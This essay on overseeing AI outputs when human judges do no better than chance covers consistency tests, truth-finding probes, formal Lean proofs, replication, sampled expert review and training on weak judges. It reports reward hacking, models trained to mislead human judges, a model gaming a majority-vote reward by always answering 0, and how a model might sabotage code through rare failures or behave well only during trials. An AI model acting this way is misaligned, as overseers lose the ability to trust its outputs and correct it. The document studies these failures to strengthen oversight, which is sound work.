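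The researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, which rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In 400,000 positions with a forced move, playing the move changed the rating by more than 0.1 in 0.4% of cases. Rotating or mirroring 200,000 positions without pawns changed the rating by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of cases and by more than 0.5 in about 180 positions. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move that allowed White to checkmate. After the move was played, Leela's estimate fell to 0%.

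Giving Leela eight times as much search cut these failures to between a seventh and a third of their previous number but did not eliminate them. A program that looked for positions likely to cause failures found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did, so a low failure rate on ordinary inputs may be misleading.

The researchers tested forecasting with two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The table shows how often each produced a strong violation. The last column is for GPT-4 when instructed to work out the opposite question and answer both together.

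| What must hold | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, answering the opposite question too |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrases get the same answer | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Sports records and running totals never go backwards | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

Randomness explained less than a fifth of the strong violations on a version of the paraphrase test. The Bayes' rule figures look especially bad partly because that measure takes a square root, so a discrepancy of only 0.04 is enough to count as a strong violation.

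In similar legal tests, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, and the researchers then made each suspect's criminal record better or worse. In 78 cases, the model refused bail to a suspect but granted it to the same suspect with a worse record. It is hard to defend both decisions, even though the right decision in any of these cases may be debatable.

### What later tests of forecasting models found

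If inconsistent models also forecast badly, an overseer could use consistency to compare forecasters before anyone knows what will happen. Paleka and colleagues tested this with ten checks and two sets of questions whose answers were known. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. Violations of one check on conditional probabilities had correlations of up to 0.92 with the Brier score, so models that violated it more tended to be less accurate. For the negation check, the correlation was about 0.6 on one set of questions and negative on the other. Part of any such correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

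In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models how likely a stock's next daily return was to fall in various ranges, then checked all the relations among 14 linked forecasts at once. They measured inconsistency as the profit per unit staked that a bettor could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. The forecasts could be made consistent by changing each one by at most this amount, and no smaller limit would be enough. The average was 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent model, and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. More consistent models were generally more accurate, but accuracy varied much less than consistency.

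Irrelevant remarks made the forecasts less consistent. When the person asking added that they felt really optimistic, GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency rose sharply, and some remarks increased it about tenfold. Averaging repeated answers helped only a little, since 95% of the answers were the same all five times.

Simple checks now catch fewer problems, so overseers need harder ones. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on questions that depend on something the model has to infer. In one item, several news sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and one of them, the Gazette, may be careful or careless. The model estimates the chance of closure directly. In separate sessions, it also estimates the chance that the Gazette is careful and the chance of closure in each case. With the correct probabilities, the two routes agree:

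0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307

Nearly all the models' probabilities for a source being careful or careless added up to 1, as they should. But the two ways of reaching the final answer often gave different results. The average gap was only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5, but much larger for some other models. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had equally large gaps on average. GLM's mostly varied with the wording of the question, so averaging across wordings would reduce them, while Gemini's tended to persist. Longer reasoning did not make answers more consistent.

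Potash also knew the correct probabilities, so could test whether inconsistency is a useful warning. Within each model, answers with large gaps had roughly two to five times the error of answers with small gaps, although the two most consistent models had only a handful of large gaps. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. An overseer could still use the gap to decide which answers to examine more closely, but it is harder to know which of the two estimates to believe. When the gap was large, the indirect estimate was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5.

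Repeating one question is a much weaker test than asking several linked ones. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) selected 995 questions that a model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. With misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, its accuracy on them fell to 33.8%. Models resisted such pressure better on topics where they also answered related questions correctly, but measuring this requires an answer key for those questions.

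Many recommendations have no answer key. For these, *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes four tests of increasing difficulty. The model chooses between two options, and the tests then repeat the question, change details that shouldn't matter, make the situation more specific, and move to a broader or related situation. A recommendation that reverses when the options swap places has no support. One that reverses when the situation becomes more specific may be reasonable advice that holds only under certain conditions. People tended to agree more on recommendations that passed more of the tests, which is encouraging, though people can agree on bad advice.

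### Searching inside a model for truth

Researchers can also use consistency to produce labels without human verdicts. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, a method of searching for truth in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

The method turns each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model reads both, and a simple formula called a probe converts the activations for each into a probability that the statement is true. Before training the probe, the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the probe could simply detect which word came last. Training then adjusts the probe to minimise

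(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities for the two statements. The first term is zero when they add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that answers 0.5 to everything. The pair 0.90 and 0.10 scores 0.01, while 0.50 and 0.50 scores 0.25.

But probabilities of 0.10 and 0.90 also score 0.01, so the method doesn't identify which direction is "true". More seriously, any feature that reverses between the two statements can satisfy the formula. Suppose each prompt mentions what a character called Alice believes. A probe that detects whether Alice would agree gives consistent, confident answers, whether or not Alice is right. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that this can happen in practice.

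### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, add a second requirement. Their method, internal coherence maximization, labels a whole collection of claims as true or false and gives the set of labels the score

α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

The method measures mutual predictability by having the model predict each claim's label from all the other claims and their labels, then adding up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to each claim's label. The constant α sets the weight of this sum.

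Suppose a set of claims includes "honesty is more harmless than lying", "writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests", and the reverse of each. Logical consistency requires only that each claim and its reverse get different labels, so it would also allow lying and cheating to be labelled as the more harmless options. The usual labelling does better on mutual predictability because it fits what the model has learned about the word "harmless".

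Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes keeps changes that lower it, though less often as the search goes on. Developers can then train the model on the resulting labels.

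A Llama model trained this way scored 90.9% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, compared with 92.0% after training on the correct labels. It scored 68.0% on judging which of two chatbot answers was better, compared with 65.5% after training on human labels.

The most relevant result for judges near chance comes from a task in which five annotators saw two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to say which was by the man. They were right on 60% of the test pairs and 54% of the training pairs. Internal coherence maximization reached about 80%, the same as training on correct labels. The annotators' labels were also perfectly consistent with one another, which illustrates how little consistency can reveal about accuracy.

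The extra information came from what the model had learned from text, not from the annotators. If the model hasn't learned the relevant concept, or doesn't connect it with the question, the method has no extra information to use. To demonstrate this, the researchers pretended to prefer poems that mention the sun and asked the model to label which of two poems was better. Its labels were no better than random guesses.

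### When something is more prominent than truth

These methods tend to find whatever feature is most prominent to the model, which may not be truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters for contrast-consistent search and several related methods, including an alternative to internal coherence maximization that uses less compute and that earlier work had found about as accurate.

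In one test, the methods had to identify which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct, but the prompt said that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to a solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the solution's tense by less than 2, probably because these features are less prominent to the model. In another test, the methods had to label political statements as factually correct or incorrect. All but one type of method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual correctness. An overseer who can't judge the statements would have trouble noticing this.

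Unbalanced training data also caused problems. People trying to detect sabotage will probably have many harmless examples and very few harmful ones. When at least 99% of the training examples were harmless computer commands, none of the methods that learned from those examples reached an AUROC above 0.75. On maths problems, contrast-consistent search did worse when every training solution was correct, but at least as well as usual when every solution was wrong.

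The third problem is questions that the model can't settle. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with claims about what governments ought to do. Ideally, a method would be confident about the maths and uncertain about the politics, but every method was about as confident on one as on the other, even when it judged the maths well.

The researchers tried two partial remedies. They trained a probe on easy questions with known answers, such as which of two numbers is larger, while also requiring consistency on the hard questions. They also combined many probes, hoping that at least some tracked truth. Both remedies sometimes helped, and combinations of probes were the exception on the political statements, but neither worked reliably. An earlier proposal, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), sorts the statement pairs into groups and normalises each separately to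 remove misleading features. Canavan and colleagues tried this on a smaller scale and did not think it changed their conclusions.

Some of these tests are artificial, and they do not include models that deliberately interfere with the method. But they show why good scores on standard tests are not enough. Canavan and colleagues warn that when nobody knows the right answers, a method could fail without anyone noticing until the consequences are serious.

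### Training a model to pass

Training a model to be consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate. Suppose it gives the right answer to a question in 40% of attempts and the same wrong answer in the other 60%. If developers reward it for giving its most common answer, they reinforce the wrong one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under such a reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 100%, whether or not that answer is right. This helps on questions where the most common answer is right, but *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the most common answer is wrong much more often as questions get harder.

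A model can also earn the reward without answering the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model trained on science problems that learned to give 0 as its final answer to different problems. In two examples, its written reasoning reached the correct answer but then ended with 0. All its attempts agreed on 0, so it received the full reward.

Researchers still disagree about when this kind of training works. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) is more favourable and examines whether errors in the votes push a model in the same direction across many questions. Errors that push in different directions could largely cancel out.

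Correcting inconsistent answers after the model gives them has similar limits. Paleka and colleagues wrote a program that replaces a model's forecasts with nearby consistent ones. If a model gives a probability of 0.60 that an event will happen and 0.50 that it won't, the program changes these to about 0.55 and 0.45. If the correct probability of the event is 0.90, this moves the first answer further from the truth and the second closer to it. The program made forecasts more consistent on the checks it used, but did not reliably make them more accurate or improve their performance on other checks.

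Training on real outcomes can improve consistency as a side effect, though not on every check. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), this training reduced violations involving two events happening together by 75% but increased violations of the negation check by 46%.

### Recognising linked questions

A model that recognises linked questions can make its answers consistent without making them more accurate. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B in one session, its inconsistency almost disappeared. Asking the questions in separate sessions makes this harder, but a model can often work out the related question. GPT-4 did so when Fluri and colleagues told it to, but its consistency improved only on the negation check.

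Overseers can therefore keep some types of check out of training and spread linked questions among ordinary tasks. Paleka and colleagues suggest choosing checks at random for each question, or training a second model to find the checks most likely to expose a contradiction.

Fluri and colleagues think consistency tests might eventually help detect lies, assuming it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. That assumption is plausible if the overseer can ask many questions about details that a liar would have to invent. But a capable model could settle on one false account and derive every answer from it. If the account has no contradictions, comparing the answers will not expose it, and the overseer needs evidence from outside the model.

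## Tests, proofs and outcomes that replace the judge's verdict

When judges do no better than chance on both an output and its parts, asking them about it in a different way won't help. An overseer can still learn something without anyone's opinion of the output, by running it, checking it with software, repeating the work or waiting to see what happens. People still have to decide whether the check measures what they care about, but that is often much easier than judging the output.

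### Executable tests

An executable test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes building RealWorld, a standard blogging site that programmers build to try out new tools. RealWorld comes with two official sets of tests. One sends requests to the site's server and checks the replies, and the other clicks through the pages in a real browser. Someone who can't read the code can still see whether the site passes both.

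Tests are easy to run, but writing good ones requires knowing what the program is for. If a test of a sorting program checks only that the numbers come out in increasing order, a program that deletes all the numbers will pass, because an empty list is in order. A model that can see the tests can write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, so it helps to keep some tests hidden, and this matters more when developers reward the model for passing.

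Passing also reveals little about rare failures. If a program fails on a share f of the inputs it will meet in use, it passes n randomly chosen tests with probability

(1 − f)^n

A program that fails on 1% of inputs passes 300 tests in a row only about 5% of the time, so 300 passes are good evidence against a failure rate that high. But a program that fails on one input in 10,000 passes all 300 tests 97% of the time. A model trying to sabotage the program would make it fail only on a rare input, which the tests would probably miss.

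### A proof too long to read

A proof can cover every input, including those no tester would think of. In a formal proof, a computer checks every step against the basic rules of logic (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Mathematicians mostly write such proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks them.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The conjecture is that all the points where this function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of about 17 million lines of Lean, found with the company's AI model Claude. Maier (2026) pointed out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the release contained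 only the code and a four-page note, with no paper. At one line a second for eight hours a day, a person would need more than a year and a half to read the code.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, which experts review.) Volunteers had worked through four questions from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post published the week before:

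1. Does the formal statement express the Riemann hypothesis? It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof file.
3. Does the code prove that statement? Two programs compared Alpöge's theorem with a separate file that contained only the statement and Mathlib.
4. Is the proof valid? Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

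Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported on the day of release that one checker, con-leche, had accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. Another, nanoda, took about 28 minutes. Both ran on large machines, and Sutherland recommends about 100 GB of memory for repeating the full check. An older version of con-leche gave no verdict because it didn't support one construction in the proof, and an overseer has to distinguish that result from a rejection.

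Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the main checks and confirmed a 76,000-line version that colleagues of Alpöge posted five days later. Rubinstein has also been writing an explanation for human readers. The 22 November draft was 265 pages long and still depended on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove. People could therefore know that the Riemann hypothesis was true before they had a full explanation of why.

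Formal proofs used to take too much work for most purposes. According to Hales, people spent about 20 work-years on a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote 13 million lines proving Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Proving software correct also took a lot of work. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose engineers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and building it. Langley expects AI to save people much of this work, because once the statement is right, it mostly doesn't matter what the proof looks like.

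Checking proofs could become a bottleneck instead. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) mentions one project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and warns that the current way of running independent checkers won't scale that far.

### When the checker is wrong

In July 2026, the proof assistant Lean accepted a false proof. Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about sequences of whole numbers, that exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs. Nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted it. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) took this as a reason to doubt the value of independent checkers, and knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main checker missed.

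The details are more favourable to independent checking. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that nanoda had a different bug from Lean's, and that the false proof needed both bugs. Nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda should have rejected the proof. Lean's developers released a fix an hour after the report.

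Lean now also has checkers that come with proofs of their own, such as con-leche, which has a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem if standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both con-leche and its proof, under close supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof, and checkers from other sources accepted the Riemann proof, which lessens the worry that the same family of models wrote both the Riemann proof and one of its checkers.

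Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. But a model can end up relying on a bug without meaning to cheat, because training favours anything that passes. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug outside the kernel that made some unfinished proofs look complete, including at least three credited to the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

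### What people still have to read

A proof checker guarantees that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and definitions, but it can't check whether the statement means what people think it means.

The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually good case. Its formal statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is not 1 or one of the known exceptions −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. This takes one line, although a reader also has to trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025), a refereed paper, described the formal statement more than a year before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof easier. Designers can copy this by having people write the statement before the AI starts work. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*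 recommends something similar for proofs that may be deliberately misleading.

It is easy to misstate a theorem. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but allows zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes it. This mistake would do little damage, because a false statement has no valid proof. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. For example, any claim about every even prime above 10 is true, because there are no such numbers.

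Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such faults in five collections of problems that developers use to test AI provers. Their software raised 4,833 warnings across 13 versions of the collections. In 398 cases it proved there was a fault, such as a false statement or contradictory assumptions. Some faults came from Lean's conventions, under which 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers. The totals count some problems more than once, so they aren't error rates, but they show that even statements in widely used collections need checking.

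Some statements are also far too long to check quickly. The Xena blog discusses an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem's formal statement means, and the blog's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them. A judge who can only guess whether those definitions are right can also only guess whether the proof is about the intended theorem.

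AI can help look for mistakes in a proof's definitions and assumptions. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), a geometry paper, describes giving an AI agent several hours to prove a stronger result than the researchers thought possible, or to refute one of the published results they had assumed. Success at either task would have exposed such a mistake, but failure is only weak evidence that there are none.

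Readers should also check which of a paper's claims the formal proof covers. OpenAI released 290 mathematical results with Lean code in October 2026, and Xena estimates that in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. In December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing an "exotic" sphere, which matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere in its overall shape but not in its smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted the proof for one such sphere, while the accompanying papers assert that there are infinitely many. The papers also give a second proof by another method. Morrison, who helped develop that method, joked in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) that "maybe it is nonsense!", since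 the second proof had no Lean version yet.

A formal proof doesn't show that the written argument beside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof of a true statement and asked for a Lean version. The chatbot replaced the faulty step and produced a correct proof. They also compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with its Lean code. One estimate in the paper needs control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but anyone who wants to reuse the paper's estimate still has to check that estimate.

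### Independent replication

An overseer can also have a second team repeat the work, then check whether the results agree. Comparing two numbers is usually easy, even for a judge who couldn't follow how either team got them.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 studies are flawed, and a replication succeeds for 80% of the sound studies but only 5% of the flawed ones. Then 725 studies replicate, and only 5 of those are flawed. Of the 275 that fail to replicate, 95 are flawed, so a failed replication is a good reason to examine a study more closely but doesn't prove that it's flawed.

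Those figures assume that the teams make different mistakes. If both use the same faulty data, a flawed study might also replicate 80% of the time, and a successful replication would provide no information. People still have to judge what the teams share, and AI agents built on the same model may share a lot. Dozens of people compiling the Riemann proof could rule out a fault in one person's computer, but they would all have missed a mistake in the formal statement.

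Repeating the work with a different method gives better protection. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe an earlier result on the Riemann hypothesis, in which Claude raised the share of zeros proved to lie on the critical line from about 42% to more than 66%. A later proof reached the same figures by a different method. If either proof contained an error, the two would be unlikely to agree.

Replicating a result takes roughly as much work as producing it, which may be little for a calculation and a great deal for an experiment. The AI agents that Gusev and Bernal Neira used also proposed laboratory experiments, which nobody had yet carried out.

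### Outcomes that arrive later

Sometimes the overseer can record what an AI predicted or recommended and wait for the result. A person who knows nothing about a company can check next year whether its sales rose as the model forecast.

A single outcome usually reveals little about the quality of advice, because good advice can turn out badly. If one model's recommendations succeed 70% of the time and another's 60%, it takes about 360 outcomes from each to tell them apart, with the same error risk and power as in the earlier sample-size calculations. Some outcomes also remain unknown. A bank that follows a model's advice to refuse a loan won't find out whether the customer would have repaid it. People also have to choose an outcome that reflects what they want, since a treatment that improves a blood test may not help patients live longer.

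Delay can make evidence from outcomes much less useful. Suppose a model makes 50 recommendations a week, 2% of them are flawed, and each takes a year to show results. By the time the first result arrives, people have acted on about 2,600 recommendations, including about 52 flawed ones. The developer may also have replaced the model by then. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) describes how a paper with unverifiable data led the World Health Organization to pause part of a major drug trial in 2020. The journal retracted the paper only afterwards.

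Waiting for the outcome is not a safeguard if the harm can't be undone. Trying a recommendation on a small scale first can help, but it exposes only flaws that appear at that scale. A model that can recognise a trial could also behave well until the trial ends.

### Expert review of a random sample

Sometimes a few experts could judge the outputs, but they have time for only a small share of them. An overseer can pick outputs at random and give the experts as long as they need, including time to repeat calculations or experiments. If a share p of the outputs is flawed and the experts catch a share h of the flaws they meet, the chance of finding at least one flaw in n outputs is

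1 − (1 − p × h)^n

If 2% of outputs are flawed and experts review 150 outputs without error, the chance that they find at least one flaw is 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95%. If they catch only half the flaws, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99^150, or about 78%.

| Outputs that are flawed | Flaws that experts catch | Chance of finding any in 150 reviews | Reviews needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | all | 95% | about 150 |
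| 2% | half | 78% | about 300 |
| 2% | 30% | 59% | about 500 |
| 2% | 10% | 26% | about 1,500 |
| 0.1% | all | 14% | about 3,000 |

The 30% row roughly matches the share of planted errors that the *British Medical Journal*'s reviewers found. A designer can measure h for the actual experts by planting flaws and counting the share they find. If the experts miss half the flaws because their attention slips, a second independent reviewer would raise h from 50% to 75%, and the chance of finding a flaw in 150 outputs from 78% to 90%. If they miss half because they don't know that kind of mistake exists, a second reviewer with the same training adds nothing.

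The calculation also assumes that experts can confirm a flaw once they have found it. Suppose instead that they catch half the flaws but also object to 10% of sound outputs, and nobody can settle which objections are right. In 150 reviews, the overseer should expect about 16 objections if 2% of the outputs are flawed and 15 if none are, a difference too small to detect in a sample of this size.

Even a perfect review of a sample measures how common flaws are without removing most of them. If 200 of 10,000 outputs are flawed, experts who review 150 will find about three and leave about 197. If they find none, the overseer can be fairly confident that less than 2% of the outputs are flawed, or less than 4% if the experts catch only half the flaws. That assurance may be enough for product descriptions, but not where one flaw could be disastrous. The AI must not know which outputs the experts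 will review, or it could take more care with those.

### Tasks with no such check

Naito lists patent examination, court filings and academic peer review as areas where mistakes can do serious harm and no mechanical check can establish whether a submission is right. The same is true of the judgement that Bowkis and colleagues worry about, which is how relevant an experiment on one AI system is to another. Software can check the experiment's statistics, and another team can repeat it, but neither shows whether it is relevant to the second system. An outcome might show that, but only after people have relied on the second system.

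Better AI does not necessarily reduce the number of mistakes that get through. Naito calculates this number as

V × p × (1 − d)

where V is the number of outputs, p is the share with an error and d is the chance that reviewers detect one. If a new model halves the error rate but people use it for four times as much work, twice as many errors get through, even if reviewers are as good as before. They may well be worse, because people tend to miss rare errors.

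Naito proposes that institutions cap the total workload they accept for review, estimating each submission's workload from features anyone can count, such as pages and references. In simulations with assumed growth rates, reviewers were overwhelmed a median of three years later under this cap than when institutions only added reviewers and better tools. The extra time would help reviewers who make mistakes because they are rushed, but not those who would do no better than chance however long they had.

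## Training a model on the verdicts of a weak judge

When a task has no test, proof or timely outcome, developers who want a model to get better at it have to train on a judge's verdicts. This is harder than using the verdicts to evaluate the model because training, unlike evaluation, changes the model's outputs. The model produces more of whatever the judge accepts, so the judge soon faces outputs unlike those used to measure its accuracy.

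### Random errors and the reward gap

Suppose a model earns 1 point when the judge accepts an output and 0 when the judge rejects it, and the judge is right with probability p on good and flawed outputs alike. A good output then earns p points on average and a flawed one 1 − p, so the gap between them is the same as an honest debater's average reward:

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

A judge who is right with probability p = 0.55 is right only 10 percentage points more often than wrong, but one training run can average over more than a million verdicts, which makes even that small difference detectable. Averaging doesn't help at p = 0.5, because the judge is right and wrong equally often.

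For a judge whose two kinds of error differ in frequency, the gap is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. At the *EduPanel* rates it is 0.44 − 0.10 = 0.34. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this gap does in a common training method. The model answers the same question several times, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. If b is the probability that an answer is flawed, b changes at the rate

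−η × (J / σ) × b² × (1 − b)²

where J is the reward gap, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and η sets the speed of training. Only J can be negative, so its sign decides the outcome. Flawed answers die out if J is above zero and take over if it is below. When half the answers are flawed, a judge who is right 55% of the time teaches a tenth as fast as a perfect one, but in this theory both eventually lead to the same place. Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by adding random errors to the rewards of a small model learning to write Python. Its accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

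When a human judge does no better than chance, the verdicts may be independent of whether an output is good but still depend on its length, confidence or tone. If the judge favors long or confident outputs, training on those verdicts teaches the model to be long-winded or confident, whereas training on random verdicts would teach it nothing.

### Systematic errors

A judge's systematic errors are worse, because training makes the bad answers they reward more common. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are good, 69% contain an ordinary mistake and 1% rest on an invented statistic. The judge accepts 90% of the good answers, 30% of those with ordinary mistakes and all of those with invented statistics. Each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by e^r, where r is the probability that the judge accepts it, and then rescales the shares to total 100%.

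| Rounds of training | Good answers | Answers the judge accepts | Flawed answers the judge flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| 5 | 86% | 85% | 47% |
| 10 | 91% | 91% | 4% |
| 20 | 80% | 92% | under 1% |
| 40 | 35% | 96% | under 1% |

The judge flags 10% of good answers throughout, and by round 10 it flags a smaller share of flawed ones. It now does worse than chance on the model's answers, even though the judge itself hasn't changed. The model's accuracy rises at first because ordinary mistakes disappear, then falls as invented statistics replace good answers. The acceptance rate rises the whole time, so a developer who sees only the verdicts can't tell when to stop training. This pattern is typical of reward hacking.

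Experiments with faulty automatic checkers show the same contrast between random and systematic errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), moderate random errors slowed training but made no significant difference to the final result. When the checker accepted answers that were only approximately right, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50, and training stalled. Wrongly rejecting answers because of their format did little lasting harm, since the model learned to avoid the format. A systematic error that the model could hardly exploit likewise only slowed training.

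A judge with systematic errors doesn't always make a model worse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that wrong programs did not become more common when a model was trained on tests that were too lenient but still separated right programs from wrong ones on average. Even so, close to half of the reward that the tests gave by mistake went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that the researchers could have identified in advance.

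### People misled by a trained model

The best-known evidence about human judges comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained one small model to answer two-option questions about long stories and another to write programs, using automatic stand-ins for human judges to set the rewards. For the questions, they used either a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on similar answers or one trained on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because people checking programs tended to write a few simple tests.

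People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question, with the story in front of them, or ten minutes for each program. The last column covers only cases that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Flawed outputs accepted, before and after |
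|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models became barely more accurate, if at all. In the first row, people went from judging somewhat better than chance to judging worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, so people had to rely on their tests. Those programs could pass every test a person wrote, while the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first. On the story questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

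Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code. During training, the software cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to fewer than 500. In 86 to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was correct.

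Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model, step-by-step reasoning and full stories for both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the other changes but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the tests with people or the programming experiment, in which the software had cut short about a third of the problems.

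*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argued that many developers cut long texts, and that withholding the story simulated people who have no time to check a long article. This defence is reasonable if the aim is to study judges who can't verify an answer. But the original paper presented its setup as standard practice and did not mention these limits. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to mislead people when neither it nor the reward model has the information needed to be right, but it provides little evidence about how often ordinary training has this effect.

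### A pass rate that rose without accuracy

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured reward hacking with a "hidden-anchor audit", in which the anchor is an answer key that neither the model nor the judge sees. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, answered school mathematics questions and judged its own answers. Training then made it favour answers it had accepted over those it had rejected.

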